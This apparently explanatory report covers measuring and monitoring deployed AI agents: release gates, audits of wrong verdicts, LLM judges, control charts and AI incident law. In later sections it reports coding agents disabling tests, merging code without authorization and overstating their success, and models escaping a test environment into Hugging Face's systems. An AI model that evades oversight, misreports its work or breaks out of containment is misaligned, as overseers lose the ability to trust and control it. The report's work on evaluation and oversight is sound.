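    unjudged = sum(t.count("unjudged") for t in tasks)

    if failed >= 13 or any(t.count("fail") == 3 for t in tasks):
        return "block"

    # Could the unjudged runs change the decision?
    if failed + unjudged >= 13 or any("pass" not in t for t in tasks):
        return "ask a person"

    return "release"
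```

A person has to decide only if the unjudged runs could change the gate's result. The gate counts all failures equally, so the shop needs a separate rule for failures that are unacceptable at any success rate, such as sending a customer's money to a stranger. The gate also treats every verdict as correct, so any errors in the check carry over into the count.

### Scores that depend on the machine

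The success rate can also depend on the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this by running the same Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. Each task comes with recommended amounts of memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the most generous set no limit. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a difference often larger than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

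Strict resource limits cause crashes, which is part of the explanation. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8 percent of tasks at the strictest setting, 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources and 0.5 percent without a limit. Yet the score barely changed between the strictest and threefold settings, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Excluding crashed runs from the count would therefore make the agent look better than it is. Rerunning them with enough memory gives a fairer result.

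Above the threefold setting, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent use methods that were impossible without it. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of standard data-analysis tools, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any code. Other models wrote the necessary mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. Whether the first approach counts as a failure depends on whether low memory use is a requirement, which the benchmark's score doesn't show.

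The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when it is busy, but has not measured this. It advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the test settings are documented and match.

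More runs don't correct this kind of error. Suppose the shop tests its old version on machines with generous limits, where it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and an equally good new version on machines with tighter limits, where it succeeds 84 percent of the time. With 214 runs per version, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent would report a regression about 58 percent of the time. With 1,000 runs, it would report one 99 percent of the time, because more runs measure the difference between the machines more precisely.

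Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system stops the run, so that a brief peak in memory use doesn't end the run. The two should be close enough that scores at either setting differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. The shop should also alternate runs of the old and new versions on the same machines over several days, so that a temporary slowdown affects both versions equally.

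## Auditing recorded failures for wrong verdicts

The release gate treats every verdict of the check as correct. To find out how many recorded failures are real, somebody has to read some of the runs. Suppose the refund agent handled 1,000 requests last month and the check recorded 200 failures, of which 150 concerned damaged items and 50 concerned gift cards. The shop can't read all 200 closely, so it audits 50:

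1. The shop draws 25 failures at random from each type of request, plus a few more for the reviewers to practice on.
2. The reviewers read the full trajectory of each run, together with the policy, the refund records and the reason the check gave.
3. Two reviewers judge every run, and neither sees the other's verdicts.
4. Each reviewer sorts the run into one of four classes: genuine failure, false failure, broken task or unclear. A reviewer who chooses "genuine failure" names the requirement that the run broke. "Unclear" is for runs whose records can't settle the question.
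5. If the two disagree, a third person decides. The shop keeps the original verdicts so that it can report how often the reviewers disagreed.
6. The shop reports the share of runs in each class with a confidence interval.

Suppose the reviewers find 13 false failures among the 25 damaged-item runs (52 percent) and five among the 25 gift-card runs (20 percent). Damaged items account for three quarters of all recorded failures, so the shop has to weight the two rates: 0.75 × 52% + 0.25 × 20% = 44%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 18 out of 50, or 36 percent.

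The sample must be random, or it can't be used to estimate a rate. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, also suggest looking at runs that came close to a step limit, tasks with mixed results and successes that took suspiciously few steps. These are good places to look for faults, but the shop should keep them out of the 50 when it calculates percentages.

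### An audit of 150 failed computer-use runs

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed much the same procedure for agents that operate websites and desktop software. They drew 158 recorded failures from the public records of five benchmarks and used eight to calibrate their written instructions for reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet classified the other 150 without seeing each other's answers. Two groups of people, also blind to each other's answers and to the models', then judged 104 of these runs. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they agreed. A majority vote settled disagreements, and the models' shared verdict stood for the remaining 46.

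According to the final labels, 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3 percent; 95 percent interval, 10.4 to 22.0). Sixteen were false failures (10.7 percent) and seven came from broken tasks (4.7 percent).

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Genuine failures | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
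| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The errors differ because the benchmarks check different things. WebArena's text matching rejected correct answers, including a list of five book recommendations from a forum. OSWorld checks the final state of a virtual computer, and its scripts rejected valid solutions that their programmers had not expected. One task also required the battery level of a machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where they ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. WorkArena checks particular fields in a business application's records, and the audit found no wrong verdicts there.

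Each benchmark has so few runs that the causes of the errors are more informative than the error rates. WebArena had five errors in 23 runs, which gives a 95 percent interval of 10 to 42 percent. WorkArena had no errors in 24 runs, but its interval still extends to 14 percent. The overall rate of 15.3 percent also depends on how many runs Dong and colleagues took from each benchmark.

Nor does the interval cover disagreement among reviewers. On the 104 runs that people read, the two human groups agreed 85.6 percent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

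κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.59, which implies a chance agreement of about 65 percent. One human group judged 20.2 percent of the 104 verdicts wrong, the other 13.5 percent, and Claude 7.7 percent. This spread is about as wide as the interval from sampling. The set deliberately included the hardest cases, so reviewers would probably agree more on ordinary ones. Even so, another panel could have reached a noticeably different total.

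A reviewer's verdicts also depend on the evidence available. When Dong and colleagues took away the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and found 8 false failures instead of 14, while Claude changed 13 and found 6 instead of 10. A text log may show that the agent clicked a button but not what appeared on the screen afterwards, and without proof of success a reviewer tends to accept the check's verdict. For the refund agent, the equivalent of a screenshot is the payment provider's record.

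### Task errors in τ-bench Airline

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited tasks instead of a random sample of runs. They studied the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy, much as the refund agent does. They began with tasks that agents almost never solved or that more capable agents did worse on, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. They then used two models to look for flaws with a written rubric, and checked every task by hand.

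They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by canceling a ticket the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Excluding these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, which implies that pass^5 on the excluded tasks was only about 1.6 percent. Removing the 25 hardest tasks from any benchmark would also raise its scores, so the new figure is only as reliable as the judgments that these tasks were flawed. Unknown to Kirgis and colleagues, a team at Amazon had already reviewed the benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. The two teams therefore agreed that about half the tasks were flawed but disagreed on nine of them.

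The models helped narrow the search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks, including 24 of the 25 that the researchers judged flawed, and GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of them. Reviewing only the tasks Claude flagged would have reduced the work by a third and missed one flawed task. Nine of the tasks Claude flagged were sound, and a team that deleted them all without review would have lost those nine.

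The same caution applies to larger automated audits. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an agent examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major issues in 25.7 percent of them. In a test on Terminal-Bench 2, the auditor found 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers had independently fixed. Only 58 percent of its findings on the affected tasks matched the maintainers' list, but that list was not exhaustive, so some of the others may be real.

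Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for this kind of work:

1. Decide what the analysis should establish. Someone looking for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, needs only a few confirmed cases and should worry most about missing one. Someone correcting a score has to control both kinds of error.
2. Confirm that the logs contain everything the question requires. Nobody can judge whether an agent broke a rule without seeing all its instructions.
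3. Write a rubric, refine it on example runs, and compare its labels with human judgments on runs that played no part in refining it.
4. Relate the labels to the outcomes, starting with how common each label is among passes and among failures. If a supposed cause of failure is more common in successful runs, the rubric may be faulty.

### Nine wrongly failed physics runs

An audit can change a score considerably even if it finds few false failures. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists made from their own research projects, graded by scripts and a reviewing agent. Each task's contributor was asked to read three runs by GPT-6 Astra and explain what went wrong. A second team of physicists checked these reports against the trajectories.

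Of the 168 runs, 143 had failed, and the reviewers concluded that nine of these should have passed. Faults in task design caused eight of the errors. In one task, for example, the instructions called for such a large grid that a correct calculation crashed. The reviewing agent made the other error because text recognition had dropped a minus sign from a correctly printed result. The reviewers also found wrong verdicts on individual criteria that did not change the final result because the run also failed for another reason.

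Overturning the nine verdicts raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate from 14.9 to 20.2 percent. After You and colleagues repaired the tasks and reran or regraded the affected runs, the rate was 19.6 percent, which suggests that the manual corrections were about right. They could correct the original scores by hand only for GPT-6 Astra, because the physicists had not read the other models' runs.

The false share of failures here is 9 out of 143, or 6 percent. The false failure rate is 9 out of 34, or 26 percent, assuming that the 25 recorded passes were all correct. The second figure is higher because most runs were genuine failures, so there were far fewer acceptable runs than recorded failures.

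### Sampling passes as well as failures

Dong and colleagues could not calculate a false failure rate, because they sampled only failures. Suppose 10.7 percent of recorded failures are false, as in their audit, and every recorded pass is correct. An agent that passes 30 percent of 1,000 runs then has 75 false failures among 375 acceptable runs, a false failure rate of 20 percent. With the same audit result, an agent that passes 80 percent has 21 among 821, a rate of 2.6 percent. Dong and colleagues also point out that their audit provides no estimate of missed failures, which are all among the recorded passes.

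Rechecking only failures also biases the score, because every correction raises it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six sets of physics questions. On four sets, they checked only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Across three of those four, they attributed 148 of 152 cases to the grader or the question. The grader for one set, PHYBench, rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6·P/18. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on PHYBench rose from 26.5 to 90.2 percent after the physicists removed flawed questions and changed the grader.

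Auditing only the questions that a model failed misses those where it was marked correct for matching a wrong answer key. It can also favor GPT-5.6 Sol over other models, since removing flawed questions that one model failed leaves in flawed questions that only other models failed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same limitation, because it started from problems that a strong model kept failing. But selection can't account for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement. On CMT-Benchmark, where the audit was not restricted to failures, the physicists kept 49 of 50 questions, repairing 29 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent.

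The remedy is to sample passes too. Mixing them with the failures also hides the check's verdict from the reviewers, who might otherwise assume that every run in front of them had gone wrong. If r is the recorded failure rate, w the share of reviewed failures that are false and u the share of reviewed passes that are missed failures,

true failure rate = r(1 − w) + (1 − r)u

false failure rate = rw / (rw + (1 − r)(1 − u))

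The shop recorded failures in 20 percent of runs and estimated w at 44 percent from its audit. Suppose its reviewers also read 100 random passes and find one that broke the policy. The true failure rate is then about 0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 12 percent, and the false failure rate is 10 percent. If the shop had reviewed only failures, it would have estimated a true failure rate of 11.2 percent.

The difference is small here because the check misses few bad runs. If one pass in ten had been wrong, the true failure rate would have been 19 percent, but an audit of failures alone would still have given 11.2 percent. Passes also need a larger sample than failures, because errors among them are usually rare. If an audit of 100 passes finds one error, the 95 percent interval for missed failures among the shop's 800 passes is 1 to 44.

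### Measuring a model used as a judge

A team that can't read hundreds of runs every month may have a language model judge them. The team has to measure the model's errors on runs whose correct verdict is already known. It needs both the false failure rate and the share of bad runs that the model passes, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. If 95 percent of runs are good, a judge that passes everything is 95 percent accurate while missing every bad run.

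In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested the judge for their benchmark, MBABench-2.0. The benchmark grades spreadsheets on 129 criteria, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol judges 109 of those criteria. For each of the 109, they used a correct spreadsheet to make one clean example and one with a deliberate violation. The judge graded every example three times. It wrongly flagged a clean example in one of 327 verdicts (0.31 percent) and missed the violation in 11 of 327 (3.4 percent).

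Experts then graded 12 spreadsheets that agents had produced. Over 1,152 verdicts, the judge wrongly flagged 1.82 percent of satisfied criteria and missed 11.1 percent of violations. These error rates were about six and three times as high, respectively, as on the handmade examples. Real work contains borderline cases that people rarely think of when they invent examples, so a set of known runs should include real ones that experts have labeled.

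If errors are independent, a false flag rate of 1.82 percent gives a perfect spreadsheet only about a 14 percent chance of getting through 109 judgments without a false flag. Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow a few recorded violations at each level of importance, which raises the chance that a perfect spreadsheet passes to 94.6 percent. They treat the resulting pass rate as an upper bound because this leniency also lets some flawed spreadsheets pass.

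Repeating the judgment removes only part of the error. When the judge graded 90 spreadsheets three times each, 90.0 percent of its verdicts on individual criteria were the same every time. A majority vote can correct the verdicts that vary, but a judge that consistently misunderstands a criterion will be wrong in all three gradings.

A judge may also be stricter with some agents than with others. You et al. had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 grade the same physics runs. On runs by GPT-6 Astra, the two judges passed 25 and 26. On runs by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 and Opus passed 44. The difference may mean that Opus favored its own work or that GPT-5.6 Sol was too strict with it, and only expert verdicts could show which. Poeltl et al. found no such effect. An OpenAI agent led an Anthropic agent by 11.3 points under an OpenAI judge and by 11.6 points under an Anthropic judge. A team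 that uses a judge to compare two agents should measure the judge's error rates on runs from both.

For the refund agent, the model only has to read an amount and a date from each message. The shop can test it on messages that state both correctly in many styles, and on messages with a wrong amount, a missing date or two conflicting amounts. Even if it reads all 50 of the correct messages accurately, its false failure rate could be as high as about 6 percent.

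### Correcting an observed rate

Once the shop knows how often a check or judge errs, it can correct the failure rate without reading more runs. As before, q is the share of runs that are acceptable, f the false failure rate and m the share of bad runs that the check misses. The recorded failure rate is then

r = fq + (1 − m)(1 − q)

Solving for the true failure rate gives

1 − q = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

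Suppose the check records failures in 20 percent of runs, catches 95 percent of real failures and wrongly fails 10 percent of acceptable runs. The true failure rate is then (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 11.8 percent. The check wrongly fails a tenth of the 88.2 percent of runs that are acceptable, so false failures make up 8.8 percent of all runs and 44 percent of recorded failures.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates, as we do here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also shows when an uncorrected score is too high or too low. The recorded failure rate is too high whenever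 the true rate is below f / (f + m). For the shop's check, that threshold is 67 percent, so the check makes any agent that fails less often than that look worse than it is.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, and reports match rates both raw and corrected for the model's errors. The model recognized 87.1 percent of matching pairs and 96.8 percent of non-matching ones. The correction mattered most where the raw match rate was 5 to 8 percent. It changed rates of around 20 percent by less than a point, because missed matches and false matches roughly cancel out at that rate.

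The shop has to estimate f and m from a limited number of known runs, which adds uncertainty. With n recorded verdicts, n_good known good runs and n_bad known bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + q²f(1 − f)/n_good + (1 − q)²m(1 − m)/n_bad] / (1 − m − f)²

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this, with a small adjustment for sample size. With 1,000 verdicts and 100 known runs of each kind, the 95 percent interval for the shop's 11.8 percent is 3.5 to 17.7 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the good runs, because most of the agent's runs are good and a small error in f affects them all. Using 180 good runs and 20 bad ones instead would narrow the interval to between 6.0 and 18.0 percent. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with about ten runs of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining runs between good and bad.

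The interval is valid only if the judge errs as often on the known runs as on real ones. If the shop measured f on easy examples and got 5 percent when the real figure was 10, the formula would put the true failure rate at 16.7 percent instead of 11.8. If the check recorded failures in only 8 percent of runs, the formula with f at 10 percent would give −2.4 percent. A negative estimate means that either chance played a part or the known good runs were harder to judge than the real ones.

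The correction is also unreliable when the judge is weak. If 1 − m is close to f, the judge fails good and bad runs about equally often, and the formula divides by a number near zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. It also notes that a team can reuse the error rates for another agent only if the judge treats both agents' runs alike.

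*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a weak judge that monitored agents carrying out customer transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. If such a judge reports defects in 10 percent of cases, the paper estimates that the true rate is between 29 and 56 percent. It calls this range illustrative for two reasons. Nobody had measured how often the judge flagged good cases, and the formula requires every rate to be in the same unit, whereas the one-in-five figure counts types of defect and the 10 percent counts conversation turns. The paper concludes that if the judge reports no defects, only human review can put a limit on how many there are.

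## Defining alerts and incidents for a deployed agent

Even if the check judges every run of a live agent correctly, somebody still has to decide what to do with the verdicts. Suppose the shop has grown and the agent now handles 2,000 refund requests a day. Most failures affect one customer, a few should interrupt somebody's evening, and the shop may have to report a very small number to an authority. Companies often call all of these "incidents", but the word covers four different things, and each needs its own criterion:

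| | Criterion for the refund agent | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired output | One run breaks the policy or another written requirement | Puts things right for that customer and logs the failure |
| Breach of a stated limit | More than 3 percent of requests fail over 30 days, or an event happens that the shop never allows | Stops releasing new versions, or stops the agent |
| Change in the failure rate | The day's failures fall outside limits calculated from earlier days | Looks for a cause |
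| Reportable incident | The event meets the definition in a law or contract that binds the shop | Reports it before the deadline |

If the agent wrongly refuses one customer, it has only produced an undesired output. If it sends one customer's money to a stranger, it has also breached a limit, even though the failure rate has barely changed. Tuesday's refund included an apology and reordered lookups, but it meets none of the criteria, so it should not trigger an alert.

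### When a change in the count means something

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out in the 1920s how to tell whether a factory process had changed. The number of defective parts varies from day to day for many small reasons, now called *common causes*, that nobody can usefully trace. Occasionally there is also a *special cause*, such as a worn tool, that somebody can find and remove. A process with only common causes is *stable*, and its daily counts stay within calculable limits. Shewhart's *control chart* plots the counts against those limits, which he set at three standard deviations above and below the average.

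If the refund agent fails 5 percent of 2,000 requests and the failures are independent, the limits are

np ± 3√(np(1 − p)) = 100 ± 3√95 ≈ 100 ± 29

or about 71 and 129. A day with 120 failures is therefore no sign of change. A stable agent has 120 or more on about one day in 40. A day with 135 failures is a sign, because a stable agent goes outside the limits on only about one day in 400.

Although a count of 120 is within ordinary variation, all 120 failures are real, not acceptable variation between runs, and the shop owes each of those customers a correction. But given the chart, the shop should not search for a reason today was worse than yesterday. A manager who demands an explanation whenever the count exceeds 100 will demand one on nearly half of all days, and a developer who edits the agent's instructions each time will add a new source of variation. To reduce a stable 100 failures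 a day, the shop has to study failures from many days together and change something that affects them all, such as the model or an unclear sentence in the policy.

A daily chart is slow to detect small changes. If the failure rate rises to 6 percent, the average becomes 120 failures a day, and the count crosses the upper limit on fewer than one day in five. A weekly chart has limits of about 623 and 777 failures in 14,000 requests, and at 6 percent the agent would average 840. The weekly chart would almost always detect the change, but only at the end of the week, so the shop can keep both charts.

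The limits are also too narrow if failures come in clusters. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that counts from deployed AI systems can be *overdispersed*, meaning they vary more than independent failures would. For example, if a courier drops a pallet of kettles, the agent might receive fifty similar requests and mishandle them all in the same way. If the standard deviation of the shop's counts has been 15 instead of 9.7, the limits should be 55 and 145, and even a count of 135 is within them. Before trusting the formula, the shop should compare the standard deviation it gives with the one observed over at least 20 or so ordinary days.

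A special cause may lie in the check instead of the agent. If the shop updates the model that reads the messages and the false failure rate rises by two percentage points, the check reports nearly 40 extra failures each day even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Counts below the lower limit are also worth investigating, because the agent may have improved or a broken log may have stopped failures from reaching the check.

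### A stable rate can still be too high

Shewhart's limits come from the agent's past performance, so they can't show whether that performance was good enough. An agent that steadily fails 100 times a day would give 36,500 customers a year a bad result and might never cross a limit.

The shop needs a limit based on how many failures it will accept. Google's engineers popularized one such limit, the *error budget*. The shop sets a target, for example that at least 97 percent of requests over 30 days must succeed. The other 3 percent is the budget, which is 1,800 failures in 60,000 requests. At 100 failures a day, the agent uses it up on day 18. The shop has agreed in advance what happens then, such as releasing only fixes, or sending the least reliable types of request to a human, until the 30-day total falls.

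An agent can also exceed the control chart's upper limit while staying within budget. An agent that normally fails 1 percent of requests averages 20 failures a day, with an upper limit of about 33. If it has 40 one day, something has probably changed and someone should investigate, even though the budget allows an average of 60. Someone who knows only that "failures are up" can't tell which of the two situations they are dealing with.

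The budget decides only when the shop changes its priorities. Each of the 1,800 customers still needs the right refund.

### Events that count at any rate

Some events should not share a budget with late or missing refunds. The shop might set a separate limit of zero for deleting a customer's data, showing it to someone else, or sending money to the wrong person, so that a single occurrence breaches the limit.

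The argument for zero tolerance is that harm such as wrongly deleting an account can be impossible to reverse and is hard to see in an average. An agent that wrongly deletes one account in 60,000 requests still has a success rate of 99.998 percent on that measure. A permitted rate could also discourage people from investigating, since one deletion a month would be within the limit even if each had the same easily removed cause.

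The usual reply is that no amount of testing can demonstrate a rate of zero. If an event has probability p in each run, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still 5 percent is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

so when a test finds no events, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the shop can say only that deletions probably happen in less than 0.1 percent of runs. At 2,000 requests a day, that could still mean two a day. To show that deletions happen at most once a year, it would need about 2.2 million clean runs, or three years of its own traffic. The runs would also have to resemble real requests. Clean tests with polite invented customers say little about a customer who tries to trick the agent.

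The reply is correct, but it refutes only the claim that an agent has been shown never to do something. Zero tolerance still makes sense as a rule that the shop stops the action concerned and investigates every time the event happens, whatever the rate. It is also a reason to prevent the event without relying on the agent's good behavior. If the agent's login has no permission to delete accounts, the shop doesn't need 2.2 million runs to know that the agent can't delete them with that login. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority like an untrusted service account's, with permissions and policy gates that the agent cannot waive.

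Zero-tolerance events need reliable evidence. A record of deletions in the customer database is better evidence than a language model flagging a transcript as dangerous, because when real events are very rare, even a very small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real events.

### Low rates and large numbers

A release gate of 120 runs has about a 99 percent chance of missing an event that happens in one run in 10,000. The deployed refund agent would produce that event 73 times a year.

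Real rates of serious misbehavior can be much higher than that. In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents, some from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from their own work. They looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission, for example by disabling tests or merging code without authorization. They also looked for agents that misled users by overstating their success. They counted a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were significant. In the public sessions, 1.9 percent contained severe evasion of monitoring and 1.8 percent contained severe overstatement of success.

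At a rate of 1.9 percent, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would have about 190 severe cases of evasion a day, yet its control chart could show nothing unusual. These rates apply to coding agents with broad access to a codebase and can't be carried over to a refund agent with four tools.

Most of the work in that study went into avoiding false positives. The judging model's instructions excluded honest mistakes from the severe class, such as misreading a log that looked like a success. A second model then made the best case that each session judged severe was innocent, and could overturn the verdict. This was necessary because severe sessions were so rare that even a small error rate could distort the count. If the process had wrongly flagged one innocent session in 100, false alarms would make up about half of the 1.9 percent of sessions counted as severe.

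### What official definitions count as an incident

Lawmakers have also had to define incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. California followed in January 2026. The definitions differ in whether they depend on harm, malfunction or departure from expected behavior, and only the last could easily cover an agent that has done nothing wrong.

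Under the EU's AI Act, an incident or a malfunction of an AI system is a *serious incident* if it causes one of four results, whether directly or indirectly:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is still the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act that the law firm updated on July 30, 2026.

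The EU AI Act doesn't define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider's documentation describes. Its examples of incidents or malfunctions include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour". Under this description, Tuesday's run could be an incident if nobody had expected the apology.

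Under the EU definition, a deviation alone could not be a serious incident, because one of the four harms must also occur. The draft adds that the harm must be one that would not have happened, or probably would not have, without the incident or malfunction. A company could go wrong by copying only the part about deviation into its own rules. If the shop told its staff to file an incident report for any unexpected behavior, it would bring back the exact-match test as an incident rule.

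The draft also limits the part about fundamental rights to infringements that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. One example is a credit scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. An agent with discretion over goodwill refunds could create a similar pattern by granting them less often to customers with such names. The policy would permit each refusal, but together the refusals might be unlawful discrimination.

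The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates actual from potential harm in its non-binding definitions, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). It defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The harm doesn't have to be serious, and the OECD has a separate category for serious incidents. Because harm from use counts even without a malfunction, an agent could follow its policy exactly and still cause an incident. That would be a sign that the policy lacked a requirement, rather than a false failure of the kind this report covers.

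An *AI hazard* is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", according to a definition quoted by beSpacific, a legal research blog. This is the easiest of the official definitions to misapply to acceptable variation, because almost any odd step could conceivably lead to some harm. Anyone who calls an event a hazard should have to say which harm it could lead to, and how.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is much narrower and applies to developers of the most powerful models. As enacted in 2025, it defines a *critical safety incident* as any of four events: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts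 only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only item on California's list that requires no harm. It does require a specific kind of conduct, and an unusual choice of words or steps would not qualify. Most of the coding sessions described above probably wouldn't either, because quietly disabling a user's tests is deceptive but is rarely evidence of catastrophic risk.

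| Definition | Depends on | Could an acceptable run trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, serious incident | One of four harms, caused by an incident or malfunction | Not alone, though a pattern of permitted decisions might |
| OECD, AI incident | Actual harm, with or without a malfunction | Yes, if following the policy harms someone |
| OECD, AI hazard | Plausible future harm | Yes, on a loose reading |
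| California, critical safety incident | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Hardly |

### What is in force in late 2026

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, starting August 2, 2026, according to an online copy of the provision. They must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 if the incident is a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

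The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on July 27, a week before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postpones the classification of systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It doesn't postpone Article 73 itself, but the reporting duty in that article applies to providers of high-risk systems, so in practice it seems to be on hold until the classification takes effect. Even then, the shop would probably not have to report under Article 73, because refund handling isn't among the high-risk uses on the Commission's page about the *AI Act*. But European data protection law, which applies whether or not an AI is involved, can require a report if the agent exposes or destroys customers'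 personal data.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU's rules on such models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

In an early incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills, and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission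 questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

In California, developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and even the versions for legislators and the governor may leave out trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The office's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, outsiders have little evidence of how developers interpret the definition of an incident.

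### How much to report

Supporters of broad reporting want it to include *near misses*, events in which only a safeguard or luck prevented harm. Their model is aviation, where pilots in the United States have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, which lets investigators learn about a hazard without waiting for a crash. Serious harm from any one system is rare, so a regulator that hears only about harm will learn slowly. In response to the breach at Hugging Face, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls for better requirements to share information.

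The main argument for narrow reporting, made in the Commission's draft, is that without a filter authorities would receive reports that require no action or attention. Vague duties also leave companies guessing what to report, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined terms in the EU definition. A company that fears a penalty may then report every oddity while another that fears bad publicity reports nothing, so comparing their totals would be misleading. The Commission tries to make companies less afraid to report by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

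Even complete reports would not show how often something happens, because ten reports could come from a thousand runs or a billion. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives only to classify causes, and don't calculate rates from them unless someone also records the exposure, such as the number of tool calls or hours of work.

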